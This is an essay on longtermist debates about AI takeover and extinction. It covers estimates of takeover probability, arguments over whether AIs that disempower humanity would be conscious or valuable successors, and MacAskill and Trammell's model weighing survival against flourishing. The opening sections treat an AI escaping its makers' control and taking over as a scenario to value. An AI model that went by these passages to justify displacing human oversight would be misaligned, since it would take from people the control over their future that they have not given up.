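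### What the AIs' future would be worth

MacAskill thinks that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, it would go on to settle the stars. Because he expects a long future either way, he sees AI safety as a question of who we want to guide that future. He also thinks there is at least an 80% chance that many conscious AIs would exist after a takeover.

Colbourn thinks the AI that took over would probably not be conscious and would value nothing that humans value, mainly because AIs share no evolutionary history or biology with us. He compared it to a virus, which might count as alive but whose survival is no comfort to anyone. Manheim also doubts that the AI would be conscious, because systems without consciousness would probably be simpler to build and more useful. Nobody knows how to create consciousness on purpose, so he thinks it would be odd if developers produced it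 by default. He would change his mind if consciousness turned out to be necessary for very high intelligence.

Moorhouse replied to Colbourn that octopuses seem to be conscious, though the last ancestor they share with vertebrates was a simple worm that lived more than half a billion years ago. If they are, either consciousness evolved at least twice, or the worm was conscious too and a thousand or so nerve cells may be enough to produce consciousness. Colbourn accepted that consciousness might have evolved more than once and that an AI could recreate it, but he still thought an AI was unlikely to.

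The octopus example weakens Colbourn's argument from ancestry. It has less force against Manheim, because octopuses and vertebrates are both animals whose nervous systems evolved to keep a body alive, and an AI might do what those nervous systems do in an entirely different way. Without an accepted theory of consciousness, MacAskill's 80% and Colbourn's near-certainty are both hard to defend.

Yet this disagreement has only a modest effect on the longtermist total. Suppose that a future full of conscious AIs would be half as good as a human-guided one, and that a future full of AIs that aren't conscious would be worthless. MacAskill's 80% chance of consciousness then gives a *v* of 0.4. If Colbourn allows a 5% chance, his *v* is 0.025. With a 10% chance of takeover, the expected loss is 6% of the human-guided future on MacAskill's figures and 9.75% on Colbourn's. The loss would fall to 1%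 only if *v* reached 0.9, which would require the AIs to do almost as much good with the universe as people would.

How much of the future is lost depends heavily on the AIs' aims. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many effective altruists picture an unaligned AI as a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, and that this is a major reason they expect so little value from AI-guided futures. The evidence, a Twitter poll, is weak, but the warning against relying on this picture is reasonable. An unaligned AI's aims could be worse or better than ours, and learning from human writing might make truly random aims unlikely.

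The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has considered which unaligned AIs we should be glad to have as successors. He notes that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, but his own standard is stricter. He gives the deliberately implausible example of a computer simulation of the Earth that runs until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. Its makers then show the inhabitants the real world and hand over control. Nobody would have designed these beings to want what we want, so they would be unaligned, but they would have families, histories and moral arguments of their own. If they would treat another civilisation well, they might make good successors.

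Christiano puts more weight on an AI's preferences than on its experiences. An AI might create conscious beings as a side effect of some other project, and those beings might happen to live happily. But if nobody with power is trying to produce good lives, he expects little of the universe to be used for that purpose. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness alone would bring *v* close to 1.

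*v* is low only if people would use the universe well, but most people today spend little of their income on making strangers' lives better. The case for human control is that people at least start with human values, and it would be a strange coincidence if an AI that had escaped its makers' control served those values equally well. Someone who thinks human values are no better than an average set of values can't rely on this argument, and would have to judge the AIs by whatever evidence there is about their goals.

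Some people hope that AIs would make better decisions than we would. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. Someone who agrees should expect a *v* above 1 for AIs of this kind. The proposal applies only after developers have aligned the AIs and tested them well, so it does not support letting an unaligned AI take over. An early takeover could prevent this handover.

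MacAskill also raises the possibility of making AI-controlled futures better in case prevention fails. With a 10% chance of takeover, raising their value, *v*, from 0 to 0.1 adds as much expected value as cutting the chance of takeover from 10% to 9%. However, improving these futures would not prevent deaths in the takeover.

### Why estimates of extinction range from under 1% to 90%

During the debate week and again in 2026, several people estimated the chance that intelligent life from Earth would end. Their numbers seem to conflict because they were estimating different things.

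| Person and date | Event this century | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, March 2025 | Humans and most other mammals die out, and no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves on Earth again | 1–5% |
| Moorhouse, March 2025 | All intelligent life from Earth dies out, including AIs | Much less than 1% |
| Colbourn, March 2025 | A misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere, and its own survival doesn't count | About 90%, without a moratorium |
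| MacAskill, May 2026 | Something prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars | Under 1% |

Moorhouse's figure is so low because he expects AIs to outlast any AI catastrophe. Colbourn doesn't say that the AI would destroy itself, so if he counted its survival as the survival of intelligent life, his 90% estimate would fall to nearly zero, and he and Moorhouse might give similar numbers.

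The gap would remain even if the others adopted Colbourn's definition. If MacAskill were certain of a takeover, he would still think it at least 80% likely that many AIs would be conscious afterwards, so he would put the chance of a takeover without many conscious AIs at 20% at most. People might survive in some of those cases, which would lower that figure further. The definitions explain why Colbourn's figure is so far above Moorhouse's, but disagreements remain about whether anyone can align a superintelligence and whether its successors would matter morally.

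MacAskill's estimate fell between 2025 and 2026. He may have become more optimistic, but he had introduced the earlier range with "idk", and the two estimates are for slightly different events. In 2026 he stressed that AI would spread to the stars even if humans lost control of it. Another participant pointed out in 2025 that anything that ended intelligent life for good would probably have to happen before people built AIs that could maintain themselves.

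That leaves a shrinking but real period of danger. A commenter, Jari, asked whether MacAskill's "under 1%" allowed for "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. These could be disastrous if someone made them before advanced AI arrived. Jari added that the next 75 years might bring other technologies that make the world much easier to destroy. MacAskill did not say how much of his estimate came from such dangers.

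### Other species and aliens

If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, another species might eventually build a civilisation. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that this would happen before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. MacAskill agrees, but puts the probability at no more than 90%.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that, if humans died out, there would be very little chance of another species evolving the ability to build up technology over generations. Eyes and flight evolved several times, but this ability may have depended on an unusual series of accidents. He therefore suspects that an engineered pandemic is the most likely way for intelligent life from Earth to end. We have only one example of a technological civilisation, so neither side has much evidence.

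If a pandemic killed every human, another species might later take our place. If the chance of that were 60%, and the species would do as well as we would, the pandemic would lose 40% of the expected value of the long-term future. At MacAskill's ceiling of 90%, the loss would be 10%. An AI takeover would leave no comparable chance of a replacement, because AIs that held on to power would already be using the resources a later species would need, and might also have destroyed the biosphere. If the AIs created nothing of value, the loss from a takeover would be two and a half times the loss from a pandemic that killed everyone and left a 60% chance of a replacement.

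Aliens might also settle the space we left empty. Forethought puts the chance at about 50%. Maxime Riché, another participant in the symposium, thinks other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources ours would have used. His estimate relies on evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. He argues that if those civilisations used the resources as well as we would, preventing extinction could be worth 75% to 90% less than longtermists suppose. MacAskill had seen aliens as a reason to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction, but thought they would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten.

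John rejected the assumption that aliens would do as well as humans. He said he can influence what people do with the future but has no influence over aliens. Riché replied that his claim was about how much good each civilisation would do on average, regardless of who can influence it. MacAskill raised a different objection, that if people can make their own civilisation much better or much worse, they can also have good reasons to think it is better or worse than a typical one.

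Riché does not extend his argument to misaligned AI, which could take resources that aliens would otherwise use. Suppose that aliens would eventually use half of our resources if nobody from Earth did, and would use them as well as we would. Human extinction would then reduce the value of the future by half. But suppose an AI with worthless goals takes over, spreads, and splits the disputed half evenly with the aliens when they meet. The aliens would get only a quarter of the resources, so the loss would rise to three quarters. With Riché's figure of 84% in place of one half, the loss would be 16% from extinction and 58% from the worthless takeover.

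## How does the arithmetic weigh survival against a better future?

The value of preventing a takeover depends on the future people would then build. Prevention secures nearly everything if that future would be excellent, but if it would reach only a tenth of what was possible, most of the value is lost even when nobody dies. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell compare the loss from catastrophe with the loss from falling short of what was possible. They conclude that the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*, where *S* is Surviving and *F* is Flourishing.

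### Deriving the model

They measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Total extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The expected value of the future beyond this century is then

(chance of surviving this century) × (value if we survive) + (chance of catastrophe) × (value after a catastrophe).

A catastrophe is anything that almost guarantees a future with a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so the second half of the sum is close to zero and is left out.

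Reaching the year 2100 is not enough, because most of the value lies in the next billion years or so. A civilisation that survived this century and collapsed in 2300 would miss nearly all of it, so those futures also count as roughly zero. Three factors remain:

The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving later if we get that far, multiplied by the value of the future if we survive both periods.

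MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now changes the middle factor. It is therefore the same for every option and can't affect which is best, so they divide by it. The first factor is *S* and the last is *F*.

The derivation also assumes that total value is roughly the sum of the values of different periods, and that *F* is positive. If *F* were negative, saving civilisation would make the universe worse, so any increase in *S* would be bad.

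MacAskill admits in *Better Futures* (2025) that the assumption about later survival isn't strictly true. He thinks relaxing it would strengthen the case for Flourishing, because protecting civilisation in later centuries looks more like work on *F* than work on *S*. That is plausible for building good institutions, but less so for defences against engineered pandemics, which could save lives this century and remain useful afterwards.

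### Points and percentages

Suppose the chance of survival, *S*, is 80%, and the value of the future if we survive, *F*, is 10% of the best feasible future. These figures are close to MacAskill's own estimates. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible future. Raising *S* by one percentage point brings it to 8.1%, while raising *F* by one point brings it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large. In general the ratio of the gains is *S*/*F*, because raising *F* helps only if we survive, while raising *S* only makes a future of value *F* more likely.

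MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare solving an equal fraction of each problem. *S* is 20 points short of 100%, and *F* is 90 points short. Removing 1% of each shortfall raises *S* by 0.2 points and *F* by 0.9 points. The gain in *S* raises the expected value by 0.02 points and the gain in *F* raises it by 0.72, so the work on *F* does 36 times as much good.

The ratio is the same if each problem is solved completely. Eliminating the 20% risk would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while eliminating the shortfall in *F* would gain 72%. MacAskill points out that raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

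A short formula gives the 36 directly. Removing a fraction *k* of each shortfall gains *k*(1 − *S*)*F* from survival and *kS*(1 − *F*) from flourishing. Dividing the second by the first gives

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*) = [*S*/(1 − *S*)] ÷ [*F*/(1 − *F*)].

This is the odds of *S* divided by the odds of *F*. An 80% chance of survival is odds of 4 to 1. The same calculation for *F*, which isn't a probability, turns 10% into 1 to 9. Dividing 4 by one ninth gives 36.

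The next table shows both measures for the three pairs of values that Forethought uses to mark out a reasonable range, and for two more pairs made by mixing those values.

| *S* | *F* | Value of a point of *F*, compared with a point of *S* | Value of removing 1% of the shortfall in *F*, compared with 1% of the shortfall in *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
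| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |
| 99% | 50% | 2 times | 99 times |
| 65% | 1% | 65 times | 184 times |

Forethought's table appears to contain a misprint. For *S* of 99% and *F* of 1%, it gives the gains from a 1% reduction in each shortfall as 0.0001 and 0.9801, which are the gains from eliminating each shortfall entirely. The correct figures are 0.000001 and 0.009801, which have the same ratio.

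Allowing for uncertainty, MacAskill and Trammell put the scale of the Flourishing problem at about 100 times that of the Surviving problem. MacAskill adds that people who take the extreme ratios seriously might have an expected ratio larger than their median estimate. But averaging ratios can mislead. If Forethought's three pairs are equally likely, the three ratios average about 3,400, but the average gain from removing 1% of the shortfall in *F* is only about 12 times the average gain from removing 1% of the shortfall in *S*. The largest ratio, 9,801, comes as much from the 1% risk, which leaves hardly any risk to remove, as from the low *F*. Survival work would achieve little if the risk were that small, but it could achieve a lot if the risk were 35%, and a donor who doesn't know the risk should count both possibilities.

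The two measures always give the same answer about which problem is larger, since both favour *F* whenever *S* is greater than *F*. They differ on how much larger, which matters once difficulty is considered. Suppose *S* is 80%, *F* is 10%, and *F* is thought to be 20 times harder to improve. If this means that a dollar removes a twentieth as large a fraction of the shortfall, work on *F* is still better, by 36 to 20. But work on *S* is better, by 20 to 8, if it means that a dollar adds a twentieth as many percentage points. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is less tractable but more neglected by similar factors, in which case the priority would depend on scale. That guess fits the proportional measure and shouldn't be combined with the other one.

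A donor choosing between two specific proposals can ignore both ratios and compare the gains. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.8% would do as much good as raising *F* from 10% to 10.025%. It is harder to know whether either grant would achieve what its applicants promise.

### When survival is unlikely

Someone as pessimistic as Greg Colbourn might put *S* at 10%. If they also think the survivors would do fairly well and put *F* at 50%, a percentage point of *S* is worth five times as much as a point of *F*, and removing 1% of the shortfall in *S* is worth nine times as much as removing 1% of the shortfall in *F*. If *F* were 80%, the ratio for shortfalls would be 36, exactly reversing MacAskill's example.

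Pessimism about survival doesn't reverse the ranking by itself. If *S* and *F* are both 10%, the two problems are equally large. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely would then have no reason to prioritize preventing it on grounds of scale, because they also expect survivors to achieve only 10% of the value they could.

*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* considers a 99% chance of extinction. In principle, the case for Flourishing still holds if a project could make the future at least 100 times better. The post nevertheless advises against such projects, because a world that survived against those odds would probably be strange. For example, terrorists might have halted AI development by attacking the data centres, or civilisation might have collapsed and people lost most of their knowledge.

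Someone trying to raise *F* would have to plan for all of these worlds. If governments behaving as expected would lead to extinction, humanity might survive because governments were unusually wise, or because they were unusually foolish and started a nuclear war that stopped AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies might improve the future in the first case and damage it in the second. Whatever upheaval saved humanity might also undo the policy that the project had established.

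The strength of this argument depends on why survival is unlikely. If survival depended only on the random starting point of a single training run, the worlds that survived would otherwise look much like ours. The post acknowledges this exception but says that stranger worlds are probably more common among the survivors. The argument therefore gives pessimists a reason to doubt that they can raise *F*, even if doing so would be valuable according to the formula.

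The formula also becomes less accurate for extreme pessimists. If *F* is 10% and *S* is 80%, the catastrophes whose value the model rounds down to zero could add at most 0.25% to the total, but if *S* is 1%, they could add almost as much value as all the futures in which civilisation survives. Someone that pessimistic might do well to work on making catastrophes slightly less bad, which the model ignores.

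### Actions that change both

Few projects change only one of the two factors. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, gives a formula that divides a project's effect into existential and trajectory impact. If the paper's *P* and *K* correspond to *S* and *F*, the existential impact is the gain in *S* multiplied by the old *F*, and the trajectory impact is the gain in *F* multiplied by the new *S*. The two impacts add up to the whole change in *S* × *F*.

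Suppose a project raises *S* from 80% to 81% and *F* from 10% to 11%. The expected value rises from 8% to 8.91%. Of that gain, 0.1 points are existential impact and 0.81 are trajectory impact. Raising *F* alone would have gained 0.8 points. The extra 0.01 exists only because both factors rose, and it is counted as trajectory impact by convention.

That extra amount is trivial for small changes but not for large ones. If *F* rose from 10% to 100%, each further point of *S* would be worth ten times as much as before. Success on either problem therefore makes solving the other more valuable.

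The two impacts can also have opposite signs. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%. That government would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

The world government's existential impact is a gain of 1% of the freer future's value, and its trajectory impact is a loss of 5%. It makes things 4% worse overall, but it is still the better choice under Maxipok because only existential impact counts. If terrorists instead had a 6% chance of killing everyone, the world government would be slightly better overall.

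A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the paper objected that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which one bad result doesn't refute. The reader asked whether people who followed some other rule would do better on average. That is a fair defence of using Maxipok as a guide, but it doesn't help in cases like this one, where people can see that the safer option would make the future worse.

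### The worlds that need rescuing

Multiplying a gain in *S* by the average *F* assumes that the worlds we save are typical. Trammell questioned this in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Suppose we don't know whether people can achieve lasting peace or will always return to war. An asteroid could hit either kind of world, so deflecting it saves an average future. Preventing a nuclear war mostly saves worlds of the violent kind, whose future may be much worse.

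MacAskill and Trammell later gave a numerical example of the idea. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with an *F* of 1%, so the average *F* is 10%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one, so the average risk is 20%.

Without intervention, catastrophe would strike 200 of 1,000 such worlds, half of each kind: 10 well-run worlds and 190 badly run ones. If a project prevents one of these catastrophes, the world it rescues has a 95% chance of being badly run. The expected *F* of a rescued world is therefore 95% of 1% plus 5% of 19%, or 1.9%. This makes a point of *S* worth about a fifth of what it seemed, and a point of *F* worth 42 times as much as a point of *S*, rather than eight times.

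The 10% is a plain average over all the worlds, but *F* is the value of the future if civilisation survives. Well-run worlds survive more often, so *F* in this example is about 12%. The rescued worlds look slightly worse compared with this higher figure.

The effect is large because the numbers are extreme. If the well-run world had an *F* of 12% and a risk of 15%, and the badly run world had an *F* of 8% and a risk of 25%, the average *F* would still be 10% and the average risk 20%. Rescued worlds would then have an expected *F* of 9.5%, and the consideration would hardly matter.

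Preventing a takeover could instead tend to rescue the worlds with the most to gain. Nobody knows how much an AI could achieve with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as efficient as possible. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerous very quickly, which makes a takeover more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. If the riskier worlds in the example were the ones with an *F* of 19%, rescued worlds would average 18.1%.

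MacAskill and Trammell raise this counterexample themselves. They think their original argument is stronger, because they are unsure how closely efficient algorithms correlate with either danger or value, but they call the matter debatable. The answer probably depends on how the takeover would have happened. If companies had ignored clear warnings in a race to build superintelligence, that would be a bad sign about how people would govern the stars. The near miss would be much weaker evidence about this if alignment had simply turned out to be a very hard technical problem.

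Rescued worlds may also stay dangerous. If the risks in the example continued at the same rate for ten more centuries, 82% of well-run worlds would last that long, but fewer than 1% of badly run ones would. The model omits this difference because its chance of later survival is the same whatever we do. MacAskill also mentions a darker possibility, that the riskiest worlds are the most likely to produce vast suffering. Preventing a catastrophe could then be harmful even if the future as a whole were worth having.

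### Takeovers that leave some value

During the debate week, a commenter in Tremlett's discussion thread asked whether a takeover would still count as extinction if some small part of the AI system had a little moral value. Using *S* × *F* requires answering the same kind of question, which the 0.1-point threshold does. The answer can determine which side of the comparison a whole field of work falls on.

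Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, and that the future would otherwise be worth 10% of the best feasible one. If the AIs' future would be worth 0.05%, the takeover counts as a catastrophe, so *S* is 80% and preventing takeovers is work on Surviving. If their future would be worth 0.5%, civilisation counts as having survived, so *S* is 100%, *F* is 8.1%, and preventing takeovers is work on Flourishing. Halving the chance of a takeover gains about one percentage point of expected value in both cases, yet someone using the odds formula to choose a career could reach opposite conclusions about the same job.

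MacAskill concedes the division can be unintuitive. He considered separating futures humans control from those they don't, but found the boundary too blurry. He also doesn't think a future outside human control would be worth nothing.

A further problem arises if worthless AIs take over space that aliens would have used well. Life from Earth would then have made the universe much worse, and because that effect is far from zero, the takeover would strictly count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to win the argument by relabelling takeovers, so they suggest setting the zero point at a future in which AIs that feel nothing spread through space and pursue a worthless goal.

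A commenter on Forethought's summary guessed that most lasting mistakes would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. On that view, many futures that MacAskill treats as survival with a disappointing outcome would count as catastrophes, and preventing them would be work on *S*.

*Existential risk, and an alternative framework* avoids the threshold by multiplying the average value of humanity's future by how long it lasts. A permanent dictatorship would then lower the average without shortening the future, so it is no longer grouped with extinction. The framework still leaves open whether a civilisation of AIs that displaced us would be part of humanity's future.

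### The best feasible future

The best feasible future, at the other end of the scale, is just as uncertain. MacAskill and Trammell define it as the future at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own estimates, so that only one future in 10,000 would be better. Completely solving the problem of Flourishing would mean making a future that good the expected result. The 72% gain measures how much value is missing, and nobody has a plan for obtaining it.

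Under this definition, the ratio can also change while our prospects stay the same. Suppose a philosopher expects a future worth 10 units and thinks the best feasible one is worth 100, so her *F* is 10%. She then reads an argument and concludes that the best feasible future is worth 1,000 units, though she still expects one worth 10. Her *F* drops to 1%. If *S* is 80%, the proportional ratio rises from 36 to 396.

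She has learned that more is at stake, which is a good reason to look for ways to improve the future. But a treaty she expected to add one unit to a surviving civilisation would still add one unit, and a point of *S* would still save a tenth of a unit. She should rank those two options as she did before, unless she also learned from the argument that the treaty would do more good than she had thought.

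## Would a surviving civilisation reach a near-best future anyway?

MacAskill's 36-to-1 ratio assumes that survivors would achieve only a tenth of what they could. If they were almost certain to come close to the best feasible future, preventing catastrophe would be nearly all that matters.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call the premise behind this view Dichotomy. It holds that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or very good, and that nothing we do can produce anything in between. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, follows from Dichotomy given two further assumptions. The first is that we can change the odds of getting a very good future rather than a nearly worthless one. The second is that differences in value among very good futures, and among nearly worthless ones, are tiny compared with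 the difference between the two groups. They accept both assumptions but dispute Dichotomy.

Because *F* is an average, it can't show whether Dichotomy is true. An *F* of 10% could mean that every surviving civilisation achieves about a tenth of what it could, or that one in ten achieves nearly everything and the rest almost nothing. In the second case, Dichotomy holds even though most survivors fail. Better values might then matter a great deal, because they could determine whether a civilisation achieves nearly everything or almost nothing, but improving them would count as reducing existential risk. Dichotomy therefore favours preventing extinction and AI takeover only if those events cause most of the nearly worthless futures.

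MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who rules the world forever. Depending on what the dictator wanted, the result could be horrific, superb or anything in between. Anyone who believes Dichotomy has to explain why middling results are unlikely, and there are three main ways to try.

### Convergence on the best values

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. They compare this to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

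In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would discover what makes a future good and care enough to bring it about. Many readers of their drafts thought so, and some expected even a world dictator to have a good chance of producing such a future.

Moral progress is the obvious evidence for this optimism. Over the last few centuries people abolished slavery in most of the world, gave women the vote and came to think that governments should answer to the governed. But people judge history by the values they were raised with, so they would tend to see progress whichever way values had changed. Much of the progress also happened because the victims organised and protested. Chickens and future people can't do that, and developers could design digital minds never to complain.

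People agree more about morality today than they might in future, partly because health and money are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only getting what you want can both support a new hospital. But if they could design new kinds of minds, the first might create beings in constant bliss who want nothing, while the second might create beings with ambitious projects and little pleasure. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

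OscarD, a commenter on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), was more hopeful. He argued that most people follow the morals of polite society, but the few who actively look for moral truth could slowly bring everyone else along. Moorhouse, who posts as finm, agreed that this could work if better moral views are more persuasive on average, but worried that some bad ideas might spread more easily, even among excellent reasoners. The process would also take many generations, and people may make permanent decisions about AI and space long before it has worked.

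Superintelligent advisers could greatly speed up moral reflection. They could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which cause many moral disagreements, and explore arguments that no human would think of. But people would have to want open-ended advice, and politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Even a willing listener might find the conclusions too strange to accept, as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

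If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, convergence is more likely, because humans, aliens and AIs might all discover those facts. But morality might require things that almost nobody wants to do. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect they won't like the moral facts have a reason not to look for them. Others think you can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case everybody could learn the facts and ignore them.

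If there are no moral facts, people will converge only if their considered preferences match very closely. Suppose two people become utilitarians who care only about pleasure. To agree on how to use a galaxy, they must also agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which physical structures produce them with the fewest resources. There may be an enormous number of experiences that no human has ever had, and a shared human nature gives little guidance on how to rank them.

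I find the argument from anti-realism stronger than the realist argument. The realist argument shows that people could fail to act on the truth, but not that they probably would if they had millions of years and good advice.

### Would the very rich spend on moral goals?

A more practical argument for optimism starts from wealth. Imagine someone whose satisfaction, *U*, depends on how much she spends on herself, *x*, and on moral goals, *y*:

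*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*).

Economists call these preferences quasilinear if *f* flattens out as she gets richer while *g* rises in a straight line. A tenth house adds less to her happiness than the first, but saving a tenth child matters to her as much as saving the first.

Suppose someone gets satisfaction *f*(*x*) = 10 ln *x* from spending *x* million dollars on herself and *g*(*y*) = *y* from spending *y* million dollars on moral goals. An extra dollar gives her more satisfaction when spent on herself until she has spent $10 million that way, so she puts everything beyond that towards moral goals. With $20 million she gives away half, and with $10 billion she gives away 99.9%, even though her moral concern hasn't grown. If AI makes everyone very rich, even people with weak moral preferences might devote almost all their resources to doing good.

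The mathematics shows only that rich people will spend most on whatever they don't tire of. That might be morality, but it might also be living for another million years, collecting galaxies, or gaining status. Someone who is already the richest person alive has no need to get further ahead, but if a thousand people all want to be the richest, their demand for wealth has no limit. Someone's moral goal could also be mistaken, and they might fill the universe with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

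Today's billionaires give only a small share of their potential income to philanthropy, which is weak evidence against the optimistic argument. Forethought puts their combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. The evidence is weak because some billionaires intend to give away their fortunes later, and all of them are far less wealthy than someone who owned a galaxy would be.

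### Is an ordinary good future close to the best?

Survivors wouldn't need to converge on anything very specific if many different futures were nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, test this idea with a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They do as they like as long as they don't harm others. There is no war, the natural world has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. According to a view the essay calls "easygoing liberalism", this future is at least half as good as anything humanity could achieve, because people are free to live the lives they want.

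Suppose you could have either a guaranteed common-sense utopia or a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. If the gamble is worse, common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best future. Most people would probably refuse the gamble. MacAskill and Assadi intuitively reject even a version with only a 0.1% chance of the best future. Anyone who trusts that intuition should value common-sense utopia at more than a thousandth of the best future, however large the best future is.

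A total utilitarian should do the opposite. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so filling one of them with happy people would achieve a twenty-billionth of what is possible, and common-sense utopia doesn't fill even one. The easygoing liberal needs a reason to think that adding happy people eventually stops making things much better.

One such reason is that value has an upper limit. For example, the value of a future might be tanh(*W*), where *W* is everyone's total welfare and tanh is a function that rises towards a ceiling. If common-sense utopia has a *W* of 1, it achieves 76% of the maximum, and a future with twice the welfare achieves 96%. On this view, most futures without a disaster end up near the ceiling, as Dichotomy requires. A ceiling also avoids fanaticism, the willingness to sacrifice almost anything for a tiny chance of an astronomically good result.

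The upper limit on value has to fall within a convenient range. A common-sense utopia would be nowhere near a much higher limit, while the world might already be close to a much lower one, which would give longtermists little reason to care about the vast future.

A ceiling also makes the value of what we do depend on lives we can't affect, which philosophers call a failure of separability. Whether it is worth creating a happy community today would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, or on how many happy aliens there are in distant galaxies. If there are a great many aliens, everything humanity ever does may change the universe's total value only slightly. Over such a small range, any smooth curve relating happy lives to total value is nearly straight. The value we add would then be roughly proportional to the number of happy people we create, and common-sense utopia would achieve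 only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

Supporters of a ceiling can avoid this by applying it only to the difference humanity makes. They must then decide how to combine good and bad things. If they apply separate curves to each and add the results, a civilisation that spread across all reachable stars could lose most of its value by using one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources for bad ends. If they subtract the bad from the good before applying a curve, a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness and one extra happy solar system counts as wonderful, although without that solar system it would be worth nothing.

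In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), OscarD proposed multiplying people's average welfare by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. This avoids the tipping problem, because one more happy solar system hardly changes the average or the population. MacAskill agreed, but said the proposal would still fail separability and would probably make near-term extinction look good.

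The last problem is that a limit on badness is hard to believe, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times as bad. If goodness stops increasing at one happy solar system while badness can grow across some 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, even a tiny chance of the worst future outweighs a near-certain utopia. Survival would then be bad in expectation, the opposite of what defenders of Maxipok want to show.

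These objections make a low ceiling unattractive, but they don't refute the judgement about common-sense utopia. Every theory here has some consequence that is hard to accept, and a total utilitarian has to accept the gamble, so someone could reasonably be unsure which theory is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who divides her confidence equally among three theories. On two of them, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best future, and on the third it is worth 0.0001, for an average of 0.53.

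That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. On that assumption, learning that the universe is larger makes the unbounded theory less important in choices about a single planet. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this should have given the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in such choices, which seems absurd. Other ways of comparing the theories give the unbounded one more influence, but none has general support among philosophers.

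### How one mistake could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think common-sense utopia might contain a serious mistake that its contented inhabitants never notice. They might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs, or spread nearly identical happy lives across the galaxy when more varied lives would be better.

The treatment of digital minds shows how hard it may be to find a safe option. If people own them as they own software, the great majority of minds might live much worse lives than they could have had. If people instead give them full voting rights, digital minds could multiply until they outvoted everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Leaving distant stars untouched is no safer, because a total utilitarian would consider them almost entirely wasted, even if some environmentalists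 saw them as a magnificent nature reserve.

Mistakes like these are especially damaging if good things multiply rather than add up. A person with a loving family, an interesting job and plenty of money may still have a poor life if she is in constant pain. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others scores 0.48, around fifteen times as much.

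The result depends heavily on how many factors there are and whether they are independent. In the right-hand column of this table, a civilisation does equally well on every factor.

| Number of factors | Average value if they are independent | Average value if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

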